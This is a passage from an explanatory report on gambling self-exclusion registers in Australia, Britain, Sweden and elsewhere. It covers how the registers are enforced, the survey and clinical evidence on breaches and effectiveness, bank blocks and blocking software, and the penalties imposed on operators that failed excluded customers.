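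The companies offered only anecdotes about the free shot, and they would be the ones paying the refunds, so it may be much rarer than they suggest. Refusing all refunds would also let a company keep money lost by people it had a duty to turn away. That would be hard to defend where the company's own bad data had caused the mismatch, as at Palmerbet.

A refund rule could depend on who caused the mismatch. The hardest case would be someone who relapses, gives a false detail to get in, loses, and sincerely regrets it. Their records would look the same as those of someone who gave a false detail intending to claim a refund if they lost.

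### Closing accounts and stopping messages

A company that learns that a customer is on BetStop must close the account permanently and pay out the balance. The law required companies to do this "as soon as practicable", and some took months. ACMA's *Unibet penalised $1 million for gambling self-exclusion rule breaches* (2025) describes an investigation that found Unibet had failed to promptly close the accounts of 954 registered customers. Forty-five of those accounts stayed open for 190 days or more. The May 2026 draft replaced "as soon as practicable" with a seven-day limit.

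Betting companies must also stop marketing to registrants, but some registrants noticed a delay. One advocate told Eccles about clients who received birthday offers during their exclusion. Others got push notifications because they hadn't deleted a betting app from their phone. Some companies sent notices about changes to an app's terms of use, which may not count as marketing but can still trigger an urge to gamble. The draft widened the ban to cover messages sent through apps and devices, and any other message the law doesn't require a betting company to send.

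Betting companies may not send promotions to registered people or cause others to send them. But affiliates, the outside marketers who bring in customers for a fee, have no direct duty under the Act and face no general ban on messaging people on the register. Several registrants told Eccles that third parties and offshore gambling companies had contacted them while they were excluded. An affiliate that bought a phone list elsewhere may not know that the list includes anyone on BetStop.

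### When the exclusion ends

BetStop emails people two weeks before their exclusion expires, encouraging them to extend it, and again after it lapses. Some of the people Eccles consulted worried that the emails might remind former gamblers that they were free to bet. He left the practice alone because many people choose to stay excluded. More than 4,000 had extended their exclusion, a third of them for life, and over 5,800 had signed up again after finishing a first term. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show whether the emails kept people away from gambling, or how many people they led back to it.

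When the ban ends, the old account must stay closed. Anyone who wants to bet again has to open a new one, and ACMA regards this extra step as an important safeguard. ACMA's *Four betting services breach gambling self-exclusion rules* (2025) describes how Ultrabet broke this rule by reopening a customer's account at the end of the exclusion and letting the person bet with it.

A new account can hide the customer's history. A company that fails to connect it to the old one may treat someone with years of heavy losses as a newcomer. Eccles recommended that companies keep the old records and use them to look for signs of harm. The draft required companies to link the accounts but restricted how they could use the old data and how long they could keep it.

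Gamstop keeps a person's data throughout the exclusion and then archives it for another seven years, according to GAMSTOP's *Can I ask you to delete my data*. Someone who signs up for five years will be on file for at least twelve. During those seven archive years, Gamstop tells operators that the person used to be excluded, and each operator may decide whether to accept them. This could prompt an operator to take more care, but the operator also learns that the customer once found gambling hard to resist.

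Eccles found that one Australian company had emailed promotions to about 170 people shortly after their exclusions ended, which was legal. He proposed that companies send former registrants no marketing until those people asked for it unprompted. Parliament passed a narrower rule. According to the Australian Government's *Strongest ever gambling reforms passed* (2026), the new law bans direct marketing of inducements, such as bonus bets, for three months after a person leaves BetStop.

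BetStop users can also leave early. After three months, they can cancel by discussing the decision with a counsellor, psychologist or doctor, signing a statutory declaration that they have done so, and waiting seven days. About 2% have cancelled this way. People who had been on the register before could apply to cancel at any time. This exemption was odd, since repeatedly joining and leaving may be a sign of harm, and the draft removed it.

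Under the draft, an application to leave the register also has no effect until the person confirms it again after the seven days. The old rule was that the register removed anyone who hadn't withdrawn the application by then. With the change, someone who applied on impulse and then forgot about it would stay excluded.

### Gambling outside the register

Even a perfect match protects people only from the products a register covers. BetStop covers only online and telephone betting and leaves out online keno, in which players pick numbers for draws held every three minutes. Lawmakers had exempted lotteries because people traditionally bought tickets in advance for draws held at set times each week. The exemption also applies to keno, though some sites let customers spend up to A$1,000 every three minutes.

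One of the three licensed keno companies, Lottoland, checks BetStop voluntarily. In a survey for ACMA, 89% of registrants had not played online keno in the year before they signed up. This suggests few relied on keno then, but the figure doesn't measure how many might turn to it once they could no longer bet. Eccles recommended extending the register to keno and similar rapid games. Parliament banned online keno instead, and the WA Government's *WA welcomes laws to protect consumers and small businesses* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date.

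Britain has a similar gap. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Coroner Flags GamStop's Exemption for National Lottery Draws After a Gambling-Related Death* that a senior coroner has told the Gambling Commission that people on Gamstop can still play National Lottery draws online. Sweden's Spelpaus covers far more, including casinos, betting venues and gambling machines, but not bingo halls, lottery tickets sold in shops or the low-stakes tables in some restaurants. Håkansson and Komzia note that these games very rarely cause the problems that bring people to treatment in Sweden. A register can reasonably leave out a low-risk product, as long as someone checks that the risk stays low.

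### Seven registers compared

The table compares BetStop with six other national registers. The British details come from Gamstop Group's *Annual Review 2024* and the coroner's case. "Early exit" means leaving before the chosen or minimum period ends.

| Register | Who runs it | What it covers | Periods | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamstop, UK | Not-for-profit company | Licensed online gambling, except National Lottery draws | 6 months, 1 year or 5 years | No |
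| BetStop, Australia | Contractor overseen by ACMA | Licensed online and phone betting | 3 months to life | Yes, normally after 3 months |
| Spelpaus, Sweden | Swedish Gambling Authority | Licensed online gambling and most venues | 1, 3, 6 or 12 months | No |
| OASIS, Germany | Regional authority in Darmstadt | Online gambling, casinos, arcades and betting shops | Usually at least 1 year; 3 months on request | No |
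| CRUKS, Netherlands | Gambling regulator | Online gambling, casinos and arcades | At least 6 months | Not in the first 6 months |
| France, 2025 redesign | Gambling regulator, ANJ | Online gambling, casinos and gaming clubs | At least 3 years | No |
| Ireland, planned | Gambling regulator | Licensed online gambling | Indefinite | No fixed term; the Act has separate rules on removal |

Registers differ in whether a ban ends if the person does nothing, so its length matters less than it seems. A fixed-term BetStop exclusion expires on its own. In Germany and France, the ban continues after the minimum period until the person asks to leave. Gamstop also requires a request to end an exclusion, followed by a cooling-off period of at least 24 hours. In December 2024, it added a five-year option that renews automatically.

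People can put off leaving the register just as they put off joining it, so a ban that continues by default may last longer than they planned. However, France's three-year minimum is a far bigger commitment for a first-time applicant than Sweden's one month.

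## How often excluded people gamble anyway, and whether exclusion helps

Joining a national self-exclusion register does not always stop people from gambling. In three Swedish studies, between 38% and 68% of people who had self-excluded said they had gambled during the ban. In a British survey, 8% of people who had joined the register said they had used unlicensed operators. The British figure covers only unlicensed operators, so it does not contradict the Swedish ones. None of these figures measures whether people gamble less than they would have without the ban, which probably matters more to anyone thinking of signing up.

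### Three Swedish studies

Sweden's register, Spelpaus, leaves people who join it few legal ways to gamble. In May 2020, Håkansson and Widinghoff surveyed 997 members of a web panel who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Sixty-five had self-excluded since the register opened 17 months earlier, and 25 of those (38%) had gambled while excluded. Thirteen had played online casino games, and nine had played land-based lotteries, which the register doesn't cover.

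Håkansson and Komzia ran a similar survey in May 2022 of 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year. Of the 135 who had self-excluded, 133 said whether they had gambled during the ban, and 65 of them (49%) had. Gambling problems were more common among those 65, of whom 89% scored 3 or more on the PGSI, compared with 69% of those who had kept to the ban.

Håkansson and Komzia suggest that breaches may have become more common. They may be right, but in samples this small, a rise from 38% to 49% could easily be chance. Both surveys also asked whether people had ever gambled while excluded, and by 2022 the register had been open two years longer, so people had had more time to do so.

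The 2022 paper's percentages for types of gambling don't match its total of 65 people who breached. It reports that 40 of them, or 82%, played online casino games, but 40 out of 65 is 62%. All the printed percentages fit a total of 49 people. Perhaps 16 people skipped the question, or perhaps someone divided by 49, the percentage who breached, instead of by 65, the number who did. The counts are safer to use, though people could name more than one type of gambling.

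| Gambling while excluded, 2022 | People | Printed share | Share of all 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online casino | 40 | 82% | 62% |
| Sports betting | 23 | 47% | 35% |
| Lotteries | 21 | 43% | 32% |
| Restaurant casinos | 12 | 24% | 18% |
| Private games | 4 | 8% | 6% |
| Illegal venues | 2 | 4% | 3% |
| Other | 3 | 6% | 5% |

The discrepancy affects the paper's comparison of the 82% with 52% in 2020, which looks like a steep rise in casino play among people who breach. With all 65 as the base, the rise is from 52% to 62%.

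The highest Swedish figure comes from a clinic. Håkansson and Åkesson (2022), in *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*, reviewed the records of people who sought treatment at a public gambling unit in southern Sweden between January and September 2021. Of the 60 patients who had self-excluded, 41 (68%) had gambled anyway. A clinic is bound to see many such people, because someone whose ban has worked has less reason to seek treatment. The study does show that the register reaches people with severe problems, since only three patients had definitely not joined it, though the records don't show whether another 11 had.

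### What Gamstop's users told Ipsos

The main British evidence is an evaluation that the research company Ipsos carried out for Gamstop between April and June 2024. According to Gamstop, the survey went to 175,000 users and 4,651 answered, a response rate of under 3%. Ipsos also interviewed 40 people at length. Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results* reports that three-quarters of respondents no longer gambled online and 48% no longer gambled at all. Only 8% said they had used unlicensed or illegal operators. More than one in four still felt a very negative effect on their finances or mental health, and people who still gambled online were more likely to say so.

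A quarter of respondents still gambled online, about three times the 8% who admitted to using unlicensed operators. Some may have played National Lottery draws, which Gamstop doesn't cover, or reached the end of their exclusion. Others may have got through to a licensed site, or used an unlicensed one without realising it. If many people did the latter, the 8% is too low.

The low response rate is a bigger worry. If 20% of the people who didn't reply had used unlicensed operators, the rate among all 175,000 would be 19.7%, compared with 8% among respondents. Nobody knows whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. People who are doing well may be more willing to answer a survey about the service that helped them, but people who are still struggling may be more eager to complain.

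### How 49% and 8% can both be right

The Swedish surveys counted any gambling during the ban, including lottery tickets and low-stakes restaurant tables that the register was never meant to block. The British 8% covers only the use of unlicensed or illegal operators. Someone who bought a lottery ticket in a shop while excluded would count toward the Swedish figure but not the British one.

The surveys also covered different groups. The Swedish surveys included only people who had gambled in the past year, so they missed those who had stopped altogether. Ipsos surveyed people who had joined Gamstop, whether or not they still gambled.

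The reported breach rate can depend heavily on who is surveyed and which gambling is counted. Suppose 100 people self-exclude. Fifty stop gambling. The other 50 gamble in the following year, 25 of them while still excluded, and eight of those 25 use an unlicensed site. A survey of past-year gamblers would cover only the second 50 people and give a breach rate of 50%. A survey of everyone on the register about their use of unlicensed sites would give a rate of 8%.

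The two groups of respondents may also have differed in how frank they were. The Swedish panel members answered anonymously, in return for shop credits worth about a euro. Gamstop's users were answering a survey for the service they had asked to protect them, and some may have found it awkward to admit getting around it.

The table compares these results with one from Switzerland, where *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* followed people for a year.

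| Study | People asked | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2020 survey | Self-excluders who had gambled online at least 10 times in the past year | Any gambling while excluded | 25 of 65 (38%) |
| Sweden, 2022 survey | Self-excluders who had gambled in the past year | Any gambling while excluded | 65 of 133 (49%) |
| Sweden, 2021 clinic records | Self-excluded patients seeking treatment | Any gambling while excluded | 41 of 60 (68%) |
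| Switzerland, 2019–2022 | People excluded at all three surveys | Unlicensed online games, at the third survey | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| Britain, 2024 survey | Gamstop users | Any use of unlicensed or illegal operators | 8% of 4,651 |

Breach rates for older schemes that cover only physical venues vary just as widely, and they are hard to interpret without knowing what researchers asked. Håkansson and Widinghoff cite a review by Kotter and colleagues in which between 8% and 55% of people excluded from casinos had gambled at a casino that was supposed to refuse them, and between 12% and 75% had gambled somewhere else.

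### Unlicensed operators and their affiliates

Of the 41 patients in the Swedish clinic records who had gambled while excluded, 28 had used unlicensed websites. Nine had used somebody else's identity or gambled in unlicensed venues, and the records don't show how the other four gambled. Excluded people can also get into licensed sites because of matching errors or because a company fails to act on a match.

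People on the register are valuable potential customers for unlicensed operators because they want to gamble and every licensed company has to turn them away. According to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025), many unlicensed sites advertise that they are outside the register, and affiliate networks promote them. Gamstop reports illegal operators to the Gambling Commission and works with it to get the promotions taken down.

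Affiliates can find excluded gamblers without a copy of the register by advertising that a casino doesn't check it. Few other people care whether a casino checks, so the advertisement mainly attracts people on the register, who reveal their declared weakness by responding. A register for AI systems would probably have the same problem, because it could bind only the companies required to check it, and a company outside it could advertise that fact.

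Estimates of how much unlicensed operators earn from excluded people are much weaker evidence than the surveys. A press release in *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) estimates that illegal operators in Great Britain took £583 million in 2024, about 7% of the online market, and £379 million in the first half of 2025, about 9%. It attributes nearly all of this to people on Gamstop and underage gamblers.

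That claim is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos survey. At the end of 2024, 466,726 people had an active Gamstop exclusion, and 8% of them is about 37,000. If the £583 million had come only from them, each would have lost an average of about £15,600 in a year. Some people with a gambling addiction do lose that much, but it seems high for an average. Underage customers may account for much of the money, the 8% may be too low, or the revenue estimate may be too high.

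Deal Me Out surveyed 100 people who had used the black market and had experience of gambling addiction, and found that 67% were using it to get around Gamstop. In response, Gamstop (2025) pointed to the 8% in its own, much larger Ipsos survey and stressed the need for robust data. The 67% is less alarming than it looks, mainly because the surveys measured different things, rather than because of sample size. Deal Me Out measured how many users of illegal sites were avoiding the register, while Ipsos measured how many people on the register used illegal sites. Both figures could therefore be right.

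Some people exclude themselves to stop a relative from gambling in their name. One woman told Gamstop that after her partner relapsed in 2020, she put her own name on the register so that he couldn't use her details to gamble online. Håkansson and Komzia suspect that relatives in Sweden may do the same, which would help explain why some people without gambling problems sign up.

When excluded people gamble on unlicensed sites at home, nobody is watching them, which also removes a deterrent that venues have. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study by Pickering and colleagues of an Australian scheme that covered many venues. About a third of participants had gambled at a venue they had named in their exclusion. Those who kept to the ban did so mainly because they feared the embarrassment of being caught.

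### Whether people gamble less

Complete abstinence is a demanding test of exclusion, and many excluded people do not achieve it. In the Swiss study, only four of the 33 people who were excluded throughout stopped gambling altogether. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm*, a rapid review, summarises a study in which 20.5% of excluded people stopped entirely and another 66.5% cut down. Some people never meant to stop altogether. Gamstop (2024) reports that 55% of respondents in the Ipsos survey had joined to give up online gambling altogether and 51% to spend less, though they could choose more than one reason.

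The Swiss study gives the most detail on how gambling changes with exclusion. It surveyed casino customers three times at six-month intervals, and 242 people took part in all three rounds. Of these, 33 were excluded throughout, 76 were excluded for part of the time, and 133 were never excluded. The Swiss ban covers casinos and licensed online gambling, but not lotteries and sports betting in shops or similar places, and it can't reach foreign websites. The table shows the average number of times people gambled per month at the first and third surveys.

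| Type of gambling | Covered by the ban | Excluded throughout | Never excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss casinos | Yes | 6.9 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 4.1 |
| Licensed online games | Yes | 9.9 → 0.6 | 1.5 → 2.5 |
| Swiss online lotteries and sports betting | Yes | 2.5 → 1.1 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Land-based lotteries and sports betting | No | 5.3 → 4.2 | 2.1 → 1.3 |
| Foreign online games | No | 5.6 → 3.0 | 2.6 → 0.9 |

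Among the people excluded throughout, gambling in Swiss casinos and on licensed online games fell by more than 90%. Online lotteries and sports betting, which the ban also covers, fell by only 56%. The two types outside the ban fell less, by 46% for foreign online games and 21% for land-based lotteries and sports betting. This pattern is good evidence that the ban itself blocked a lot of gambling, because if these people had just lost interest, all five types should have fallen by similar amounts.

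It also counts against the idea that exclusion just moves people to foreign sites. On average, the excluded group played on those sites less often a year later, and the share who used them at all fell from 54.5% to 30.3%. People who were never excluded also cut back on foreign sites, so the ban may not have caused the fall. But a wholesale shift to unlicensed gambling would have produced a rise.

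Spending and symptoms also fell. The share of the excluded group who spent at least 1,000 Swiss francs a month on gambling fell from 58% to 27%, although the share who gave no figure rose from 6% to 21% by the third survey. The study measured symptoms with the South Oaks Gambling Screen, a 20-point questionnaire on which a score of 5 or more indicates probable pathological gambling. The excluded group's average score fell from 4.97 to 2.79, while the average for people who were never excluded stayed at about 1.3.

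The 2024 review describes a study by McCormick and colleagues in which problem gambling symptoms had fallen after six months of exclusion. The fifth of participants who had tried to breach the ban also improved, but less. Hing and colleagues found that exclusion had similar short-term results to counselling and that people stopped gambling sooner, though some might need psychological treatment to sustain the change. An earlier Gamstop evaluation found that 82% of users had stopped or reduced their gambling, and 70% reported less anxiety and stress.

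Swedish users interviewed for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* also described major benefits, although breaches remained a problem. Some had signed up partly to prove to people close to them that they were willing to quit, which a ban can help do even if the person later gambles.

Less is known about what happens when a ban ends. Luquiens and colleagues followed online poker players over seven years and found that more than two-thirds returned to gambling after their first exclusion. In another study, the same team found that players spent less time and money overall than a matched group in the year after their exclusion expired. But heavier gamblers who had excluded themselves for less than three months spent no less money than their matches. The Swedish interviewees wanted clearer obstacles to returning to gambling when an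 exclusion ends.

The Swiss study recommends a minimum of six months, up from the current three, partly because symptoms fell less among people who were excluded for only part of the year. But that group started with an average score of 2.59, about half that of the people excluded throughout, so they had less room to improve. People who keep a ban in place may also be more determined to stop. A six-month minimum may still be sensible, but this study isn't enough to show that.

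### Why it is hard to prove that exclusion is the cause

People usually sign up when things are going badly. Suppose that in every four months, a man loses £300 in each of three and £1,500 in the other, an average of £600 a month. If he joins the register straight after a £1,500 month, a researcher who compared that month with his average afterwards would find that his losses had fallen by 60%, even if the register had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it inflates the apparent benefit in any study that only compares people before and after they sign up.

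In the Swiss study, the comparison group started with fewer symptoms than the excluded gamblers. At the first survey, 10.8% of the comparison group scored 5 or more on the South Oaks screen, compared with 48.3% of the excluded group. People with few symptoms can't improve much, so their flat average is weak evidence of how the excluded group would have fared without a ban. The contrast between covered and uncovered gambling is more convincing because it compares the same people.

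Dropout is another problem. The Swiss study began with 346 people and kept 242. The researchers had calculated that they needed 80 people in the excluded group, but they ended up with 33. If people who relapsed were more likely to stop answering, the results are too favourable. Swiss casinos also closed twice during the pandemic, which may also have affected the results, though the questionnaire asked people to leave out the lockdowns.

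Many people seek other help around the time they self-exclude. At the second Swiss survey, 14 of the excluded gamblers had sought such help in the previous six months. The study found no significant effect of this help on gambling, but with so few people it could easily have missed one.

A randomised trial would deal with most of these problems, because chance would decide who was excluded. The 2024 review describes one, in which Caillon and colleagues tested a seven-day exclusion on online gamblers at risk of gambling problems. The exclusion reduced cravings and mistaken beliefs about gambling but did not change how people gambled in the short term. Normal exclusions are much longer, so we can infer little from this result about bans of six months or five years.

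Longer trials would be difficult because researchers could hardly refuse a ban to someone who had asked for one. They could instead offer extra support or a longer default term to some people chosen at random. Håkansson and Åkesson propose using records of gambling and loans to see what changes around the dates of exclusion and breach. Researchers would then also not have to rely on people's memory and honesty.

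An earlier review by Ladouceur and colleagues, summarised in the rapid review, concluded that self-exclusion works only in the short term and that long-term data were lacking. The more recent poker and Swiss results are somewhat more encouraging, but they cover only about a year. Even so, *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* notes that the Lancet Public Health Commission on Gambling recommends self-exclusion as an essential consumer protection. The evidence seems good enough to support that recommendation, but it doesn't show that a register is sufficient treatment for an addiction.

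### What bank blocks and blocking software add

Two other tools can block gambling that a register can't. Most British banks let customers block gambling payments on their cards, usually through the bank's app. Every business that takes cards has a category code, and the bank declines payments to those with a gambling code, whether online or at a physical venue. The block stays on until the customer removes it, and most banks then wait 48 or 72 hours before allowing gambling payments again.

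That delay is itself a small precommitment, because someone who switches off the block on a Saturday night can't act on the urge until at least Monday. But it is far shorter than Gamstop's six-month minimum, so someone whose urge lasts several days can outwait it.

Gamban's *Impact Report* contrasts the company's blocking software, which stops a phone or computer from opening gambling sites and apps, with Gamstop, which relies on the identity details a person has registered. The software covers gambling sites worldwide, so it can block unlicensed casinos that don't check Gamstop's register.

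| Tool | What it recognises | Does it reach unlicensed sites? | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | The person's identity details | No | Unlicensed operators and uncovered products |
| Bank block | The category code on a card payment | Yes, if the code is right | Wrongly coded payments, other cards and other ways to pay |
| Blocking software | Gambling sites and apps on a device | Yes | Other devices, removal of the software, and physical venues |

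The main argument for using the tools together is that they fail in different places. Someone who finds an unlicensed site on a phone without the software may still have the payment declined. But the bank's block works only if the gambling company has the correct category code, and the companies most likely to accept excluded customers may also be the least careful about having the right one. Each cardholder also has to switch on their own block, even on a joint account.

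### TalkBanStop

A British partnership called TalkBanStop combines the National Gambling Helpline, run by the charity GamCare, with free Gamban software and registration with Gamstop. Advisers may also suggest a bank block. The partnership began as a 12-month pilot in December 2020 and is still running.

GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) says that the partnership is working. It reports that 68% of users found it "much easier" to reduce their gambling when they used more than one element, and another 20% found it "a bit easier". Just over half (54%) strongly agreed that combining tools with support had changed their behaviour.

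Those percentages come from a one-hour online group session with 55 people, so 68% is about 37 people. The organisers recruited them through a survey of people who had claimed a free Gamban licence, so anyone who rang the helpline but gave up before getting the software could not take part. There was no comparison group, and participants had to judge how they would have managed with a single tool. People who use three forms of protection may also be more determined to stop than people who use one.

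The records of who took up the tools are more reliable. In 2023–24, helpline advisers sent out 13,015 links for free Gamban software, and 71% led to a sign-up. The rate fell to 53% the following year, possibly because the process for claiming a licence had changed, and has since risen to 59%. GamCare acknowledges that these figures measure uptake, not reduction in harm. Still, it seems that even people who have just asked for help often don't finish signing up, and that changes to the process may make a big difference to how many do.

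In the wider survey of 1,767 Gamban users, 81% had also registered with Gamstop, but only 37% had spoken to GamCare. Younger people in the group session more often started with the software. Some users apparently want to block their gambling without talking to anyone about it, like people who join BetStop without naming a support person. GamCare therefore recommends letting people start with whichever tool they find first and prompting them to use the others, which seems better than requiring them to call the helpline.

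Participants in the session also said that, even with several layers of protection, they could still gamble through foreign sites, with cryptocurrency or in physical venues. Some thought the software was too easy to remove from certain devices, and others had struggled with installation or identity checks. Several wanted someone to contact them after they signed up, and the report suggests check-ins after a week, a month and then at longer intervals. None of the three tools blocks television gambling advertisements, which one participant said were on at every time of day and made things really hard.

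## What operators gain when exclusion fails

When a self-excluded person gets into a licensed betting site and loses, the company that should have refused the bet keeps the money unless someone makes it pay. The temptation to let such a customer bet grows with how much the customer is worth, and in online gambling a few customers are worth a great deal.

### The highest spenders

The best British figures come from company records, which are more reliable than surveys because people misremember what they lose. In *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, Forrest and McHale (2024) analysed 139,152 accounts at seven companies over the year to June 2019. Those companies had 85.5% of Britain's licensed online betting revenue and 37.5% of the revenue from online casino games, slots and bingo. In an Australian survey study that the paper cites, only 4.1% of customers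 estimated their losses over the previous thirty days to within 10%.

Forrest and McHale ranked accounts by the amount staked and added up what each group lost. Ranking them by losses would have made the biggest losers seem to supply more than 100% of revenue, because about one customer in ten finishes the year ahead and other customers' losses pay for those winnings.

| Accounts ranked by stakes | Minimum staked in the year | Share of revenue |
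|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | £70,176 | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | £12,420 | 66.9% |
| Top 10% | £4,568 | 79.0% |
| Top 20% | £1,389 | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | – | 0.5% |

Stakes are much larger than losses because people win some of their money back and bet it again. The companies kept 8.7% of betting stakes and 4.2% of stakes on casino-style games. The paper's averages imply a loss of about £275 per account, so if 1% of accounts supplied 37.4% of the revenue, those accounts lost about £10,300 each on average. Someone who only just made the top 10% had probably lost a few hundred pounds over the year, and accounts in the bottom half lost less than £3 each.

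Bank records can show a person's gambling across several companies, which no single company's records can do. *Across the Bettor-Verse* (2025) examined bank data from just over a million users of a British credit-scoring service. About 650,000 of them gambled in 2022, with a median net loss of £95, and about 3% were disproportionately heavy gamblers. An American study reported in Vixio's *Online Casino Boosts Tax, Gambling Problems, US Study Says* found that the highest-spending 3% supplied about half of operators' net revenue. Among customers of one British building society, the top 10% of gamblers spent an average of £745 a month, including on the lottery, according to SBC News' *Nationwide data raises alarms about minority of UK gamblers* (2026).

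### People with gambling problems

High spenders and people with gambling problems overlap, but they are not the same group. A wealthy man may lose £10,000 a year without trouble, while a loss of £1,500 may ruin someone on a low income. Forrest and McHale cite research in which only 7–12% of gamblers who exceeded suggested safe limits came to harm.

*Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes a Finnish survey in which people with problem gambling were 2.8% of the sample and accounted for 18.8% of the spending, while the highest-spending 4.2% accounted for half. Only 29% of those high spenders had a gambling problem, and just over half of the people with a gambling problem were not high spenders.

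The share of revenue that comes from people with gambling problems varies widely between products. In a Connecticut study, the 1.8% of residents with gambling problems supplied 21.5% of legal gambling revenue (CT Mirror, 2024). They supplied 12.4% of lottery revenue and 51.0% of sports betting revenue. Another 4.9% of residents were at risk, and they supplied roughly half of the total revenue. A policy aimed only at people who already have a gambling problem would miss that half.

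Tom, LaPlante and Shaffer, in *Does Pareto Rule Internet Gambling?*, linked the account records of 1,384 online gamblers to a short screening test for gambling problems. Among the small group responsible for most of the activity, 38% to 67% screened positive, depending on the measure of activity. That is higher than the Finnish 29%, but the test may flag people more readily, since at least 24% of the lighter gamblers also screened positive.

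Companies' own figures are far lower. Kindred Group, a betting company that says it aims to earn nothing from harmful gambling, attributed 3.2% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2024 to high-risk players. The share fell to 2.7% the next quarter, partly because Kindred left unregulated markets, according to iGaming Capital. These figures depend on which players the company detects, so a company with a worse detection system could report a lower share. Kindred may still earn less from high-risk players than its rivals do.

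None of these studies measured how much self-excluded people would lose if companies let them back in. People who ask for a ban have probably been losing far more than the median customer, and some of them must be among the top 1%.

### When lax exclusion pays

Let R be the revenue a company keeps from an excluded customer, p the chance that a regulator detects the failure, and F the penalty if it does. Considering money alone, lax exclusion pays when:

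R > p × F

Suppose a customer loses £10,000 a year, close to the average for the top 1% of British accounts, and the chance of detection is 1%. To deter the company, the penalty has to exceed £10,000 ÷ 0.01, or £1,000,000. With a 20% chance of detection, a penalty above £50,000 would be enough. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real chance because nobody can count the failures that regulators miss.

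Regulators often impose one penalty for many failures, which changes how large the penalty must be to deter a company. Suppose the company lets in 100 of these customers and keeps £1 million. If each case independently has a 1% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If that case leads investigators to all the others, a single penalty of about £1.6 million, or £16,000 per customer, is enough to offset the expected gain. If they investigate only the cases that surface, the penalty for each must still exceed £1 million. Searching a company's records after the first complaint can therefore deter as much as a huge increase in fines.

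The inequality leaves out the possible loss of the company's licence. If the licence is worth £100 million, even a one-in-10,000 chance of losing it over one customer costs the company £10,000 on average, which cancels the gain. Bad publicity can drive away other customers, and the excluded person may sue. A compliance officer's conscience may also lead them to refuse to ignore a failure, or to report it, which makes detection more likely. But a lax company saves the cost of good controls as well as keeping the customer's losses.

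The incentive works even if nobody makes this calculation deliberately. When a fault locks out paying customers, the company loses money at once and engineers will probably fix it that day, but a fault that lets excluded customers in brings in money and may produce no complaints for months. The same neglect could develop in any business that earns money from people it has promised to leave alone, including an AI service funded by advertising.

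### Penalties in Australia and Britain

In January 2026, Australia's regulator, ACMA, announced findings against six betting companies in *Six wagering providers breach gambling self-exclusion rules*. The failures varied and included letting people on BetStop open accounts or bet, and sending them marketing. Tabcorp paid A$112,680 and gave a court-enforceable undertaking to commission an outside review of its customer checks and train its staff. LightningBet, Betfocus and TempleBet had to commission independent audits and carry out the recommendations. BetChamps received a formal warning, and ACMA had not yet finalised its action against Picklebet.

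Tabcorp's penalty equals the yearly losses of about eleven customers who each lose A$10,000. ACMA did not announce how much Tabcorp had earned from the excluded people, so the penalty may have been many times the gain or only a fraction of it. All six companies' breaches dated from 2024, so at least a year passed before the public learned of them.

In Britain, Sky Betting and Gaming has paid penalties twice. Bdaily's *SkyBet handed £1m penalty after failing to protect vulnerable consumers* (2018) reports that 736 self-excluded people had gambled through duplicate accounts and 50,000 had received marketing. The whole £1 million, divided among the 736, comes to about £1,360 each. Even if the company had been certain of getting caught, the penalty would have exceeded its revenue from those people only if they had lost less than that on average.

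Four years later, the company paid a £1.17 million fine for emailing an offer of free spins to 41,395 self-excluded customers and 249,159 people who had unsubscribed from its marketing, according to SBC News' *UKGC fines Sky Bet £1.2m for self-excluded email blunder* (2022). The fine was only about £28 for each self-excluded person, but the company had little to gain from people who couldn't log in. According to iGB Affiliate's *Sky Betting and Gaming fined £1.17m over self-exclusion breaches*, the head of the Gambling Commission said that the fine would have been "a lot higher" if any of them had been able to gamble. Basing the penalty on what a company stood to earn fits the inequality, but it undervalues the harm to someone who reads the offer and gambles on another site.

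Most of the other British marketing cases also look like carelessness. Fletcher's *Paddy Power fined for marketing to self-excluded players* reports that Paddy Power paid £490,000 after its app sent football odds to people on Gamstop. Grace Media paid £60,000 in June 2025 for marketing to self-excluded customers, which CMS's *Gambling operators hit by flurry of Gambling Commission regulatory action* attributes to human error. In November 2025, 888 UK paid £86,843 for another breach of the self-exclusion code. It had found and reported the error itself, and the Gambling Commission's *Sanction for 888 UK Limited* (2025) confirms that the controls on logging in and gambling still worked.

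In August 2026, the Gambling Commission (2026) announced a penalty against Holland Park Leisure, an arcade operator, and reminded the industry that licences require operators to take part in a shared exclusion scheme. The company must pay a fine and undergo an outside audit of its procedures and staff training, according to Gaming Intelligence.

The Commission can impose much larger fines. It fined Platinum Gaming £10 million for failings that included poor anti-money-laundering checks, about two years after a £2.9 million fine, according to Focus Gaming News' *Gambling Commission fines UK gambling operator £10m*. Like Sky Betting and Gaming, Platinum Gaming got into trouble again after paying a seven-figure penalty. These two cases suggest that a fine alone may not be enough to make a company fix its systems, but they can't show that fines don't work, because companies that improved after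 a fine would not appear among the repeat offenders.

### RTM v Bonne Terre

A lawsuit could in principle make a company pay for the harm even when the regulator does nothing. Britain's main test of this is the case of a man the courts call RTM, who described himself as a reformed gambling addict. He had used Sky Betting and Gaming, whose companies include Bonne Terre. According to Osborne Clarke, he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner when he activated his account. Between 2017 and 2019, the company placed cookies, processed his personal data and sent him targeted marketing. He sued for compensation, claiming that this had made him gamble and lose more.

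In January 2025, the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. The judge accepted that he had taken deliberate actions that indicated consent, but found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. This made his consent invalid and the company's use of his data unlawful.

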